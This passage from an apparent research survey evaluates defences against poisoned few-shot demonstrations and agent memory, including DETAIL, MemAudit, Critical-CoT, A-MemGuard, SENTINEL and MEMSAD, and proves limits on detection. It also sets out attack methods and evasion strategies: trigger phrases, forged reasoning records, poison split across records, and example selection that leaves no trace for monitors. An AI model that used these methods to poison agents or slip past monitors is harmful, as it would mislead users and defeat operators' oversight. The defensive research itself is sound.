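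Tests on demonstrations have been less encouraging. In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) put wrong labels on 10 of 100 examples and ranked all 100 by their average contribution to the model's accuracy. The ten lowest-ranked examples included only two to four of the mislabeled ones, depending on the model, task and version of the method. Leave-one-out ranking caught one to three, and a random ranking would catch one on average. This may be partly because some wrong labels do little damage, while some correct demonstrations make answers worse, as Qiu and colleagues found.

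Measuring influence through attention takes less compute, but similar examples can also mask each other's influence here. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) found that when several texts support the same output, the model's attention spreads across them, so each one looks less important. Its method therefore scores many random subsets of the texts and averages the results. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it identified were injected instructions, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100.

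A detector can also depend on repetition. TRACE, the detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), looks for influential words that recur across retrieved documents. It becomes less sensitive when an attacker plants only a few documents.

### DETAIL: influence from a single run

*DETAIL* (2024) estimates the influence of every demonstration without removing any. It relies on a theory that a model learning from demonstrations behaves as if it were fitting a simple regression to them. DETAIL fits such a regression to find the examples that affect it most.

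1. Run the model once on the prompt. For each demonstration, take the activations at the last token before the label, from a middle layer. This gives a vector m(xᵢ), with 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b.
2. Shrink the vectors to about 1,000 numbers with a random projection. This step is optional and makes the calculation about ten times faster.
3. Turn the labels into numbers yᵢ and fit a ridge regression, which finds the weights β that minimise Σ(m(xᵢ)β − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖². The last term discourages large weights.
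4. For each demonstration, compute the gradient gᵢ, which shows how its own error would change if the weights changed. Its self-influence is gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where H describes how sharply the average error curves as the weights change.
5. Rank the demonstrations by self-influence and inspect the highest first.

Suppose we reduce the activations for each of the cinema's five reviews to one number, 1 for the three favourable reviews and −1 for the two unfavourable ones. The labels are 1 for positive and −1 for negative, but somebody has labelled one unfavourable review positive. With λ practically zero, the best weight is β = 0.6. The regression predicts 0.6 or −0.6 for the four correctly labelled reviews, missing each by 0.4, and −0.6 for the mislabelled one, missing it by 1.6. The self-influence is 0.32 for each correctly labelled review and 5.12 for the mislabelled one.

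This label check infers the right label from the other demonstrations, so it can work when the labels are private codes, but it fails when most of the demonstrations are mislabeled. If three of the five labels are flipped, the best weight becomes −0.2, and the two correctly labeled reviews get higher scores (2.88) than the three flipped ones (1.28).

The researchers tested DETAIL on 100 sets of 20 demonstrations, with four random labels flipped in each set. They replaced the label names with meaningless letters so that the models had to learn the task from the demonstrations. Checking four of the 20 at random would find 0.8 wrong labels on average. Leave-one-out did little better than random checking, while DETAIL found wrong labels much earlier in the checking and took about a tenth of the time.

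A business that rents its model could compute the scores on an open model instead. In another test, the researchers used Vicuna-7b to choose which ten of 20 demonstrations to drop, then gave the rest to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 18 points higher on average than when they dropped ten at random. They measured each demonstration's influence on 20 separate labelled examples, so a defender would need a few reliable labels.

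However, random flips differ from an attack because they go in different directions, so models can partly average them out. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to learn linear regression from examples. Random noise in the labels made little difference until it reached about a tenth of the labels' normal spread.

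If an attacker mislabels only reviews of one studio's films, the errors will be consistent with each other. The regression may then learn to predict the label from the studio's name, in which case none of the flipped reviews will stand out. ICLAttack uses correct labels, so its examples should fit the regression as well as clean ones do.

### MemAudit: tracing harm back to a memory

Influence is easier to use after an attack, when the defender knows which query and output to examine. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply it to agent memory in *MemAudit*. They start with logs of harmful events and look for the stored records that caused them.

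For each harmful event, MemAudit removes one retrieved record, lets the agent retrieve again and replays the query. It scores the record higher if the harm disappears without it, and adds up these scores over all the events. It also compares records across the whole memory and gives a second score to those that contradict similar records. The final ranking weights the replay score at 60% and the contradiction score at 40%, and MemAudit deletes the top-ranked records.

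The tests used the query-only attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues. In one task, the poisoned records made a question-answering agent give a wrong letter whenever a question contained the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular dental product when the user wanted a toothbrush. Poisoned records made up 20% of the first memory and 15% of the second. The table shows the attack success rate before and after deletion:

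| Agent | Before | Replays only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

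(For DeepSeek on questions, the paper also gives a figure of 0% under what appear to be the same conditions.)

Replays alone left much of the attack in place, probably in part because similar records masked each other's effects. The harm score is either 0 or 1, so if two records can each cause the harm, removing only one of them doesn't change the score.

The results depended heavily on the 60% weight. At 40% or 80%, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time. An operator with a different memory might need a different weight and would have to choose it without knowing which records were poisoned. The success rates also don't measure how many unpoisoned records MemAudit deleted.

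MemAudit stopped working when the poison became more common. With GPT-4o, the attack on questions still succeeded 60% of the time after deletion when poisoned records made up 25% of the memory, and 90% when they made up half. On shopping, the rate was 86.7% when poisoned records made up 24% of the memory. Tan and colleagues explain that both scores weaken at this point because removing one poisoned record leaves others that cause the same harm, and the poisoned records no longer conflict with their neighbours. They suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory instead.

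### MDP: masking words in the input

Removing individual words can also reveal a trigger. If a trigger controls the answer, hiding it should change the model's output much more than hiding any other word. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses this idea in a detector called MDP.

MDP works with RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks. To classify a film review, a user might add "the movie is ___" after it and have the model predict the missing word. MDP runs such a prompt on 16 trusted examples of each class and stores the probability the model gives to every word in its vocabulary.

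It then measures how close a new input's probabilities are to those of each trusted example. For two classes, this gives a list of 32 distances. MDP hides a random word in the input, recomputes the distances and checks how much their ranking has changed. It repeats this with other words hidden and flags the input if the amount of change varies a lot depending on which word is hidden.

The tests covered five collections and five attacks. MDP missed 0% to 11% of the inputs with triggers, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less. ONION missed 4% to 81%. The trusted examples were important to MDP's result. When the detector measured only how much the model's confidence in its answer varied, it missed 10% to 83%.

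MDP's best results also relied on prompts made of trained vectors instead of words. With word prompts, it missed up to 38% of the inputs with triggers.

MDP was built for attacks in which the backdoor is in the model's weights, the trigger is in the query, and the few-shot examples are clean. If the attacker instead poisons the few-shot examples and leaves the weights clean, MDP would be comparing suspicious inputs with a reference set that the attacker helped to write. A query with a trigger might look normal beside examples that contain the same trigger.

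The defender could use a separate set of vetted examples as the reference. But if the cinema website had 32 film reviews that it knew were clean, it could put some of those in the prompt instead.

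## Using language models to inspect and compare examples

Besides a wrong label, a demonstration can contain a reasoning step that doesn't belong or advice that skips a safety check. A monitor can prompt a language model to look for these problems. It can also have the model predict what each example would lead an agent to do, then flag the one that would lead to a different action from the rest.

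### Looking for a step that doesn't belong

BadChain adds a false step to the end of a worked solution, where a careful reader could spot it. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) trained models to check the demonstrations in a prompt for steps that the problem doesn't justify.

One of their demonstrations asks how many lollipops a boy gave away if he had 20 and has 12 left. The solution correctly subtracts 12 from 20 to get 8, but then multiplies by 5 to get 40 because the question ends with the phrase "In arcane parlance". When a new question ends with the same phrase, an undefended model usually multiplies its answer too.

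Asking a model to look for contradictions doesn't help much. An earlier defence, Chain-of-Scrutiny, checks whether the reasoning and the final answer agree, and here they do, because 8 × 5 is 40. In Truong and Le's tests, the attack still worked 60% to 64% of the time with this check. It is better to ask the model whether anything in the problem justifies the multiplication.

To create training data, Truong and Le wrote poisoned demonstrations with about 50 triggers. They gave these to a clean model with an instruction to look for suspicious steps, and the model pointed out the false step before solving the problem normally. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned the defended model on the prompts and responses, along with an equal number of clean examples. After this first stage, GPT-OSS-20B raised false alarms on 13.4% of clean prompts. A second stage trained it to prefer the better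 of two responses, such as a normal answer over a false alarm. This lowered the false alarm rate to 1.0%.

The table gives ranges across school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model | False step flagged | False step repeated, no defence | False step repeated, Critical-CoT | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94–99% | 82% | 0.4–0.8% | 1.0% |
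| Llama 2 13B | 98–99% | 84% | 0.6–0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98–99% | 87% | 0.5–0.7% | 0.8% |

On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B failed to flag the false step about 6% of the time but repeated it only 0.7% of the time. It must have ignored some false steps without reporting them, so an operator relying on its flags would miss some attacks.

The test triggers were not in the training data. The models also did well on new kinds of task: after training on arithmetic, they flagged 93% to 97% of false steps in multiple-choice questions, where the false step moves the answer to the next letter.

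But the false step always came after a complete, correct solution, in both training and testing. The models may have learned to treat anything after a finished solution as suspect, in which case they could miss a false step in the middle. They could also miss a planted success that skips a safety check, because its fault is a missing step. ICLAttack's film reviews contain no reasoning to check.

Critical-CoT requires fine-tuning, which may not be possible for a business that rents its model. Truong and Le tried putting the instruction and some examples in the prompt instead, but this made every prompt longer and caused false alarms. In one case, the model mistook the words "For Christmas" in a harmless question for a trigger. The business could also run a fine-tuned open model as a separate monitor.

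### Auditors for agent memory

An auditor is a second model that reads the records an agent has retrieved and removes suspicious ones. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to act as security analysts and remove anything manipulative, toxic or incoherent. The agent then received what was left.

Liu and colleagues tested the auditor against AgentPoison and the query-only attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues. Both attacks plant records that the agent uses as examples, so these results are more relevant to poisoned demonstrations than tests on jailbreaks are. Across 12 combinations of attack, task and model, the auditor lowered the attack success rate in nine, made no difference in one and coincided with a higher rate in two. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate of the query-only attack on general-knowledge questions fell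 from 90.8% to zero, while that of AgentPoison on one set of hospital records stayed at 100%. Liu and colleagues used the auditor as a baseline for their own defence, so they had little reason to refine its instructions.

The choice of model can greatly affect the results. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on a language model's assessment of its safety and relevance. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 candidates scored above 0.4, and the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 harmless ones, because their scores were identical.

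Both models are old, and a current one might judge the records better. It would still need a way to check whether a record is true, since a false record can be as well written and relevant as a true one.

### Why content filters pass poisoned records

Llama Guard is a model that Meta trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, based on content such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A record that gives the wrong location for a hospital patient's data contains no such content.

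Sunil and colleagues, drawing on the paper by Dong, Xu and colleagues, explain that the query-only attack gets past such filters because its text gives a plausible reason for a normal task. Hospitals sometimes change references in a database, and whether a particular change is genuine depends on the database, which the filter can't access. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such changes against a trusted copy of the data.

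Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller filter on safe and harmful prompts. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentPoison still succeeded in every test on one set of hospital records, though its success rate on another fell from 100% to 36.4%. The filter read only the first 25 tokens of each record, so it may have missed some poison that came later.

If the poison arrives in a document, a monitor could scan the document before the assistant reads it. An early scan is especially useful when a separate program updates the memory after the conversation, because the assistant has already processed the hostile text by the time of the update. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories their attack planted, but the protection was unreliable across models and against attacks adapted to the defence.

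### Records that look harmless one at a time

An attacker can also split the poison across several records. For example, someone could tell an agent in separate conversations that the company has two servers, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address. Each message is plausible, but together they lead the agent to send its work to the attacker's server.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared this with two other attacks: a single harmful record, and a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, which they ran on ten models. The poison consists of false facts, preferences, instructions and task states rather than worked examples, so the exact rates may not hold for demonstrations. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted:

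| Defence | One harmful record | Several plausible records | A dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The judge and the consistency check both assess each record before the agent stores it. They barely reduced accuracy on clean tasks, which stayed close to 94%. The consistency check did best on single harmful records, perhaps because a false fact often contradicts information the agent already has. The judge did better on dormant records, possibly because an instruction about next month's report may not contradict anything.

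When filters ran before storage, attacks that used several records often failed only because the agent didn't retrieve all of them. When it did, the attacks caused the harmful response in about 84% of cases. In those cases, a monitor that reads the retrieved records together would at least have the whole attack in its input.

### Comparing conclusions with A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares what an agent would do on the basis of each retrieved record. A poisoned record may read like an ordinary one and still lead to a different action. The method has five steps:

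1. Retrieve the records that match the query, as the agent normally would.
2. For each record mᵢ, have a language model derive a reasoning path ρᵢ, the steps it would take if it followed that record.
3. Compute a divergence score dᵢ, which measures how far ρᵢ is from the other paths.
4. Drop the records with high scores and answer the query using the rest.
5. Save the dropped paths as lessons in a separate memory, which the agent consults later to avoid the same mistakes.

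Liu and colleagues tested A-MemGuard alongside the auditor. The table shows attack success rates for agents that work with two collections of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and for one that answers general-knowledge questions:

| Attack and task | Model | No defence | Auditor | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |
| AgentPoison, eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
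| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 37.6% | 12.1% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| AgentPoison, questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 21.5% | 7.0% |
| AgentPoison, questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Query-only, eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% | 72.7% | 14.4% |
| Query-only, eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Query-only, MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
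| Query-only, MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Query-only, questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Query-only, questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 20.8% | 0.0% |

A-MemGuard lowered the attack success rate in all 12 cases and beat the auditor in ten, but more than 60% of attacks still succeeded in three cases. Ten queries took about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens, compared with 214 seconds and 64,000 tokens for the auditor.

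A-MemGuard could also make the agent worse at ordinary work. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different retrieval method, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on harmless eICU queries was 74.8% without a defence and 44.9% with A-MemGuard. On MIMIC-III, it fell from 47.3% to 18.3%. One likely cause is that A-MemGuard drops useful records. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records an agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the clean ones.

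None of these tests used a fixed few-shot prompt. A-MemGuard might work less well on one, because the cinema website's honest reviews are supposed to have different labels. A model that follows a single positive review may answer differently from one that follows a single negative review, even if neither review is poisoned.

### When most of the records are poisoned

A-MemGuard assumes that most of the retrieved records are clean. Suppose an agent has to publish a sales file and retrieves four records. The clean records lead it to check the file first, while the poisoned ones lead it to publish straight away. Let the distance between two records be 0 if they lead to the same conclusion and 1 if they don't. Each record's divergence is its average distance from the other three, and the monitor drops any record whose divergence is above 0.5.

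| Retrieved records | Score of each clean record | Score of each poisoned record | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean, one poisoned | 0.33 | 1.00 | The poisoned record |
| Two clean, two poisoned | 0.67 | 0.67 | All four |
| One clean, three poisoned | 1.00 | 0.33 | The clean record |

With three poisoned records, the monitor removes the agent's only good advice. It may then save a note that checking the file is a mistake to avoid, which would also make later answers worse.

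An attacker may not need to plant many records to win this vote, because only the retrieved ones count. In the MemoryGraft experiment, planted successes made up less than a tenth of the records in memory but nearly half of those the agent retrieved.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard when most of the records were forged. The forged records falsely claimed that the agent had already done its safety checks. On a hospital-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, and A-MemGuard made no difference, whether it compared records using simple rules or a language model. On a question-answering agent, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials without a defence and 46% with A-MemGuard's simple rules. On a shopping agent, the rates were 48% and 38%. With 50 trials per condition, those differences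 could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also found that A-MemGuard gave only partial protection as they increased the number of planted records from 4 to 64.

Comparing conclusions may also fail when the poison is spread over several records, as in MemPoison, even if the poisoned records are a minority. The record about the faster server does not lead to a harmful action by itself, so its path may not diverge from those of the other records.

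### Misleading an agent with genuine records

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested A-MemGuard on attacks that change how an agent forms its memories. Their agent condenses its experiences into a policy, so they had to adapt A-MemGuard to it, and the original might do better or worse. They counted an attack as successful only on queries that the agent handled correctly both with no memory and with a clean one. These are the success rates on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

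| What the attacker changes | No defence | Language model as judge | A-MemGuard, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored policy itself | 31.7% | 30.7% | 31.7% |
| Some experiences, replaced with invented ones | 66.2% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| The situations that the experiences come from | 70.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Which genuine experiences the agent keeps | 68.9% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| The order in which the agent processes them | 56.8% | 53.6% | 21.4% |

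Of these attacks, invented experiences are the most similar to a planted success in agent memory, and A-MemGuard reduced the attack success rate for them by only 2.3 percentage points. It worked much better against changes in order.

MemForm also offers some of the best evidence that an attacker can do harm by choosing which genuine examples an agent keeps. Pan and colleagues fixed a pool of experiences and the number the agent could keep, then changed only which ones it kept. Across six recent models, the harmful selection changed the agent's decision in 52% to 84% of the multiple-choice queries they counted. They built the cases to test this effect, so the results don't show that most selections are dangerous.

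As with the hand-picked reviews of 3D films, the evidence is in the examples the attacker left out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded correctly to 28.8% of these queries after learning from the harmful selection, but 96.2% after learning from the whole pool. A monitor with access to the pool could form one policy from the selection and another from the pool, then check whether they lead to the same decisions. This would work only if the attacker hadn't also altered the pool.

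### Checking sources and claims with SENTINEL

Karamchandani and colleagues designed a defence called SENTINEL that doesn't rely on a majority. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model to check each record before the agent stores it, and the check takes less than a millisecond. Its first four layers search for suspicious words and assign a risk value based on the record's declared source: 0 for the agent itself, 0.4 for an outside tool and 1 for an unknown source. SENTINEL rejects records whose value is too high.

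The fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, looks for signs that somebody has forged a record of the agent's reasoning:

- The record reads like the agent's own reasoning but has an outside or unknown source.
- It refers to more earlier runs than the memory contains.
- It has an unusual number of stock phrases about established practice.
- It claims perfect results over a large number of runs.
- It opens in a way that is typical of forged records.

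Each sign can add at most 0.2 to the score, and the Reasoning Guard rejects any record that scores above 0.5. A record that fully shows three signs scores 0.6 and is rejected. If it fully shows only two signs, it scores 0.4 and is added to memory.

With SENTINEL, the attack never succeeded on the hospital-records or shopping agents, and it succeeded 6% of the time on the question-answering agent. In a separate test, SENTINEL accepted all 326 harmless records, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

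Only the Reasoning Guard stopped this attack. On the hospital-records agent, removing it raised the attack's success rate from zero to 100%, while removing any one of the other layers made no difference. The source labels didn't help because the attacker could write to the memory and name the agent as the source. If the memory system assigned the labels, they would be harder to fake, but they wouldn't expose records like those in MemoryDojo, which the agent itself wrote.

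The good results are also less surprising because Karamchandani and colleagues took the list of stock phrases from their own attack's templates. The Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection when they tested a paraphrased version of the attack, written with knowledge of SENTINEL's patterns.

The check on earlier runs is the most promising of the five because it compares a claim with evidence outside the record. It currently finds claims by searching for set phrases, so rewording can defeat it too. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest having a language model verify the claims in each record. That would depend less on exact wording, but it would add a model call every time the agent stores a record.

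## What an informed attacker can hide

SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an adaptive attack, which is one designed by people who know the defense's rules. A better monitor might have caught the attack, but how well any monitor can detect poisoned examples is limited by how closely they resemble clean ones.

### A limit on every detector

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 if clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution, and 1 if no example could come from both.

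Write C for the distribution of clean examples, P for that of poisoned ones, and F for the set of examples that a detector flags. The detection rate is P(F) and the false-alarm rate is C(F). The limit takes two lines to prove:

1. TV(P, C) = max |P(E) − C(E)|, over all sets of examples E
2. F is one of those sets, so P(F) − C(F) ≤ TV(P, C)

If the total variation distance (TV) between clean and poisoned examples is 0.2, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 25% of poisoned examples, however much computing power it has. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a similar limit on AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 when TV is 0.2. To catch 90% of poisoned examples with a 1% false-alarm rate, TV must be at least 0.89, which means clean and poisoned examples can barely overlap.

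The limit also lets us calculate a minimum distance from a detector's results. A perplexity threshold would catch about 63% of the film reviews to which ICLPoison had added tokens, with 5% false alarms, so the distance for those reviews must be at least 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58. For synonym swaps, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.11. The true distances could be much larger, because perplexity reduces a whole review to one number.

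The distance also depends on what the monitor can see, and it may be larger if the monitor knows who added each example.

### Selecting examples without leaving a trace in any of them

An attacker who only selects genuine examples can reduce the distance for a single example to zero. Suppose half of the cinema's positive reviews and half of its negative reviews mention the acting. For queries about some films, the attacker picks negative reviews that mention the acting and positive reviews that don't, and does the opposite for an equal number of other queries.

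A mention of the acting predicts the label perfectly within each prompt, but across all the prompts half of the negative reviews mention the acting, just as in the pool. If the attacker otherwise picks at random, a demonstration from a poisoned prompt has the same distribution as a clean one. A monitor that scores demonstrations one at a time will therefore flag poisoned and clean ones equally often.

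A monitor that reads all five examples together can do much better. In a randomly chosen prompt, the acting matches the labels perfectly in one direction or the other with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%. Flagging every such prompt would catch all the poisoned ones with a 6.25% false-alarm rate.

An attacker with one fixed aim has to leave some trace in individual examples. If 2% of all reviews mention 3D and the attacker puts two such reviews in each five-example prompt, the distance for a single review is at least 0.38. The attacker can reduce this distance by spreading the bias over a larger store. For example, the attacker could choose which 1,000 reviews to keep so that 55% of the negative ones and 45% of the positive ones mention the acting. The distance for a single review is then only 0.05, so a monitor that checks reviews separately can catch at most 10% of the attacker's reviews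 at a 5% false-alarm rate. However, a test on the whole store would detect the bias about 94% of the time.

That test works only if the monitor is set to check mentions of the acting specifically. If it has to check 1,000 possible features while keeping false alarms at 5% of stores, it needs a much stricter threshold and detects the bias only about 23% of the time.

Two theoretical results explain why the size of the set matters. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two distributions differ at all, the distance between sets of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the sets grow. For small sets, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that the distance between sets is at most the distance between single examples multiplied by the number of poisoned examples.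 With five poisoned examples and a distance of 0.05 for each, the distance between prompts is at most 0.25.

This second result assumes that the attacker draws each example independently, so it doesn't cover an attacker who coordinates the examples within a prompt. MemForm showed that a harmful selection of genuine experiences can change an agent's decisions, but nobody seems to have measured how small the distance can get before the harm disappears.

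### No detector for every attack

A large distance doesn't guarantee detection either. Suppose an attacker secretly picks one in every thousand possible reviews and uses only those. Their distance from the full set of reviews is 0.999. Anyone with the attacker's list could detect the poison almost perfectly, but the reviews look ordinary to a monitor without it.

Pichler and colleagues prove a general version of this for detectors that know the clean distribution exactly but don't know the attacker's. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector, some combination of clean data and attack makes it no better than guessing, even if clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. With a finite number of possible examples, detection can work in principle, but the detector may need an impractically large amount of data. For MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten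 digits, it would need at least 10⁹⁴² samples to bring the error rate down to 10%.

Pichler and colleagues study poisoned training data, but their proof also applies to a set of demonstrations because the detector in it has access to the examples themselves. They conclude that detection requires some assumption about the attack or the data. A perplexity filter, for example, relies on the assumption that poison is improbable text.

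### Why detection may be as hard as answering correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives another reason to doubt claims about detectors. In the paper's setting, an attacker can alter an input, such as an image, by up to a distance ε. A system with a detector can either label the input or reject it. The system is robust if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε.

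Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never rejects an input and is still right for every altered version within ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for something the system accepts, and use the label it gives.

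The search always succeeds because the system accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered input. Anything the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance.

The same argument works if the input is a whole few-shot prompt and distance is measured by the number of changed words. Suppose a monitored model either answers correctly or raises an alarm whenever an attacker changes up to ten words in the demonstrations. Then one could build a model that answers correctly after any change of up to five words, without using an alarm. Anyone who claims that the monitor works this well should therefore be prepared to claim that such a model can be built.

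The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly can't be longer than going through B. The number of changed words and the number of records by which two memories differ both obey it. The length of a single inserted passage doesn't, because two insertions in different places don't make one passage. Tramèr notes the same problem with stickers that an attacker places on part of an image.

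The proof also allows unlimited time for the search. Changing five words in a 50-word prompt, with 10,000 words to choose from, gives about 2 × 10²⁶ possibilities. So a practical detector doesn't guarantee a practical robust model, and detection could still be easier. Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that they seemed to need more data instead. That evidence came from image classifiers in 2021, and the same may not be true of language models.

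Tramèr applied the result to 14 published image detectors. The reported results for twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

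### Can an attacker keep the trigger rule secret?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when a backdoor's trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of its poisoned training data, the attacker can't keep producing new triggers that nobody else can learn to recognize. Such triggers would work like digital signatures, which are easy for their owner to produce and practically impossible for anyone else to forge.

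If a training procedure installs the rule, it does so by learning the rule from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. On three published attacks with triggers in grammar, style or word choice, the attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

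The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender must already have labelled examples of triggers, and a monitor usually has none before an attack succeeds.

It also doesn't apply directly to prompts, because it covers training and requires the attacker's rule to be in the labels, whereas ICLAttack leaves every label correct. But part of the reasoning may carry over. A model that learns a trigger from five demonstrations has to get the rule from text that the monitor can also read. A complicated secret rule would be hard to teach that way unless the model already knew it. A rule triggered by the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" is easy to learn, and it escapes notice because nobody knows to look for that sentence.

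### The cost of hiding

None of these limits accounts for the attacker's goal, which is to change the model's answers. Making poisoned examples look more like clean ones may make them less effective. The designers of MDP, the word-masking detector, argue that it forces attackers into this kind of trade-off.

For poisoned training data, *RPP* (2026) proves that its detector will catch a poisoned sample if the trigger's size is within a certain range. The upper limit of that range rises as the backdoor becomes more reliable. The calculation adds random noise to inputs, so it doesn't transfer directly to words.

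For agent memory, the possible cost is in retrieval, because a planted record has to resemble the queries that the attacker is targeting. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses this resemblance to detect planted records before the agent stores them. MEMSAD works in four steps:

1. Keep the embeddings of recent queries.
2. When a new entry arrives, compute its cosine similarity to each of those queries. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
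3. Average the entry's highest similarity with its mean similarity to get a score.
4. Reject the entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for known harmless entries.

If harmless entries average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, MEMSAD rejects anything above 0.50.

Gowda's main theorem, which he calls gradient coupling, links detection to retrieval. Let R be an entry's highest similarity to any recent query, and let D be the detector's score. If D = g(R) and g always increases, the chain rule gives

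∇D = g′(R) ∇R, with g′(R) > 0

The two gradients point in the same direction, so any small change to the embedding that lowers the suspicion score also lowers the retrieval score. This is almost obvious when the suspicion score is R itself, because the detector and the retrieval system use the same number.

### Checking MEMSAD's assumptions

The theorem is exact only for a detector that uses the highest similarity alone. MEMSAD also uses the mean similarity, so applying the theorem to it requires assuming that lowering one of the two does not raise the other too much. Gowda found that this held for all six embedding models he tested.

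An agent can also retrieve an entry that has a lower retrieval score. An agent that fetches five records takes the five most similar, even if none is very similar. Suppose MEMSAD rejects entries that score above 0.50, and the fifth most similar record has a similarity of 0.42 to the query. An entry whose similarity and score are both 0.46 would pass the check, and the agent would retrieve it. Honest records of common tasks also resemble frequent queries, so a useful record might score as high as a planted one.

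MEMSAD is supposed to catch every planted entry that is closer to the target query than any harmless entry is, provided the gap exceeds two standard deviations plus an allowance for errors in setting the threshold. Gowda calls this guarantee a certified detection radius. The proof requires the target query to be in the recent history and not to be an outlier there. Gowda says that a malicious user can void the guarantee by filling the history with chosen queries.

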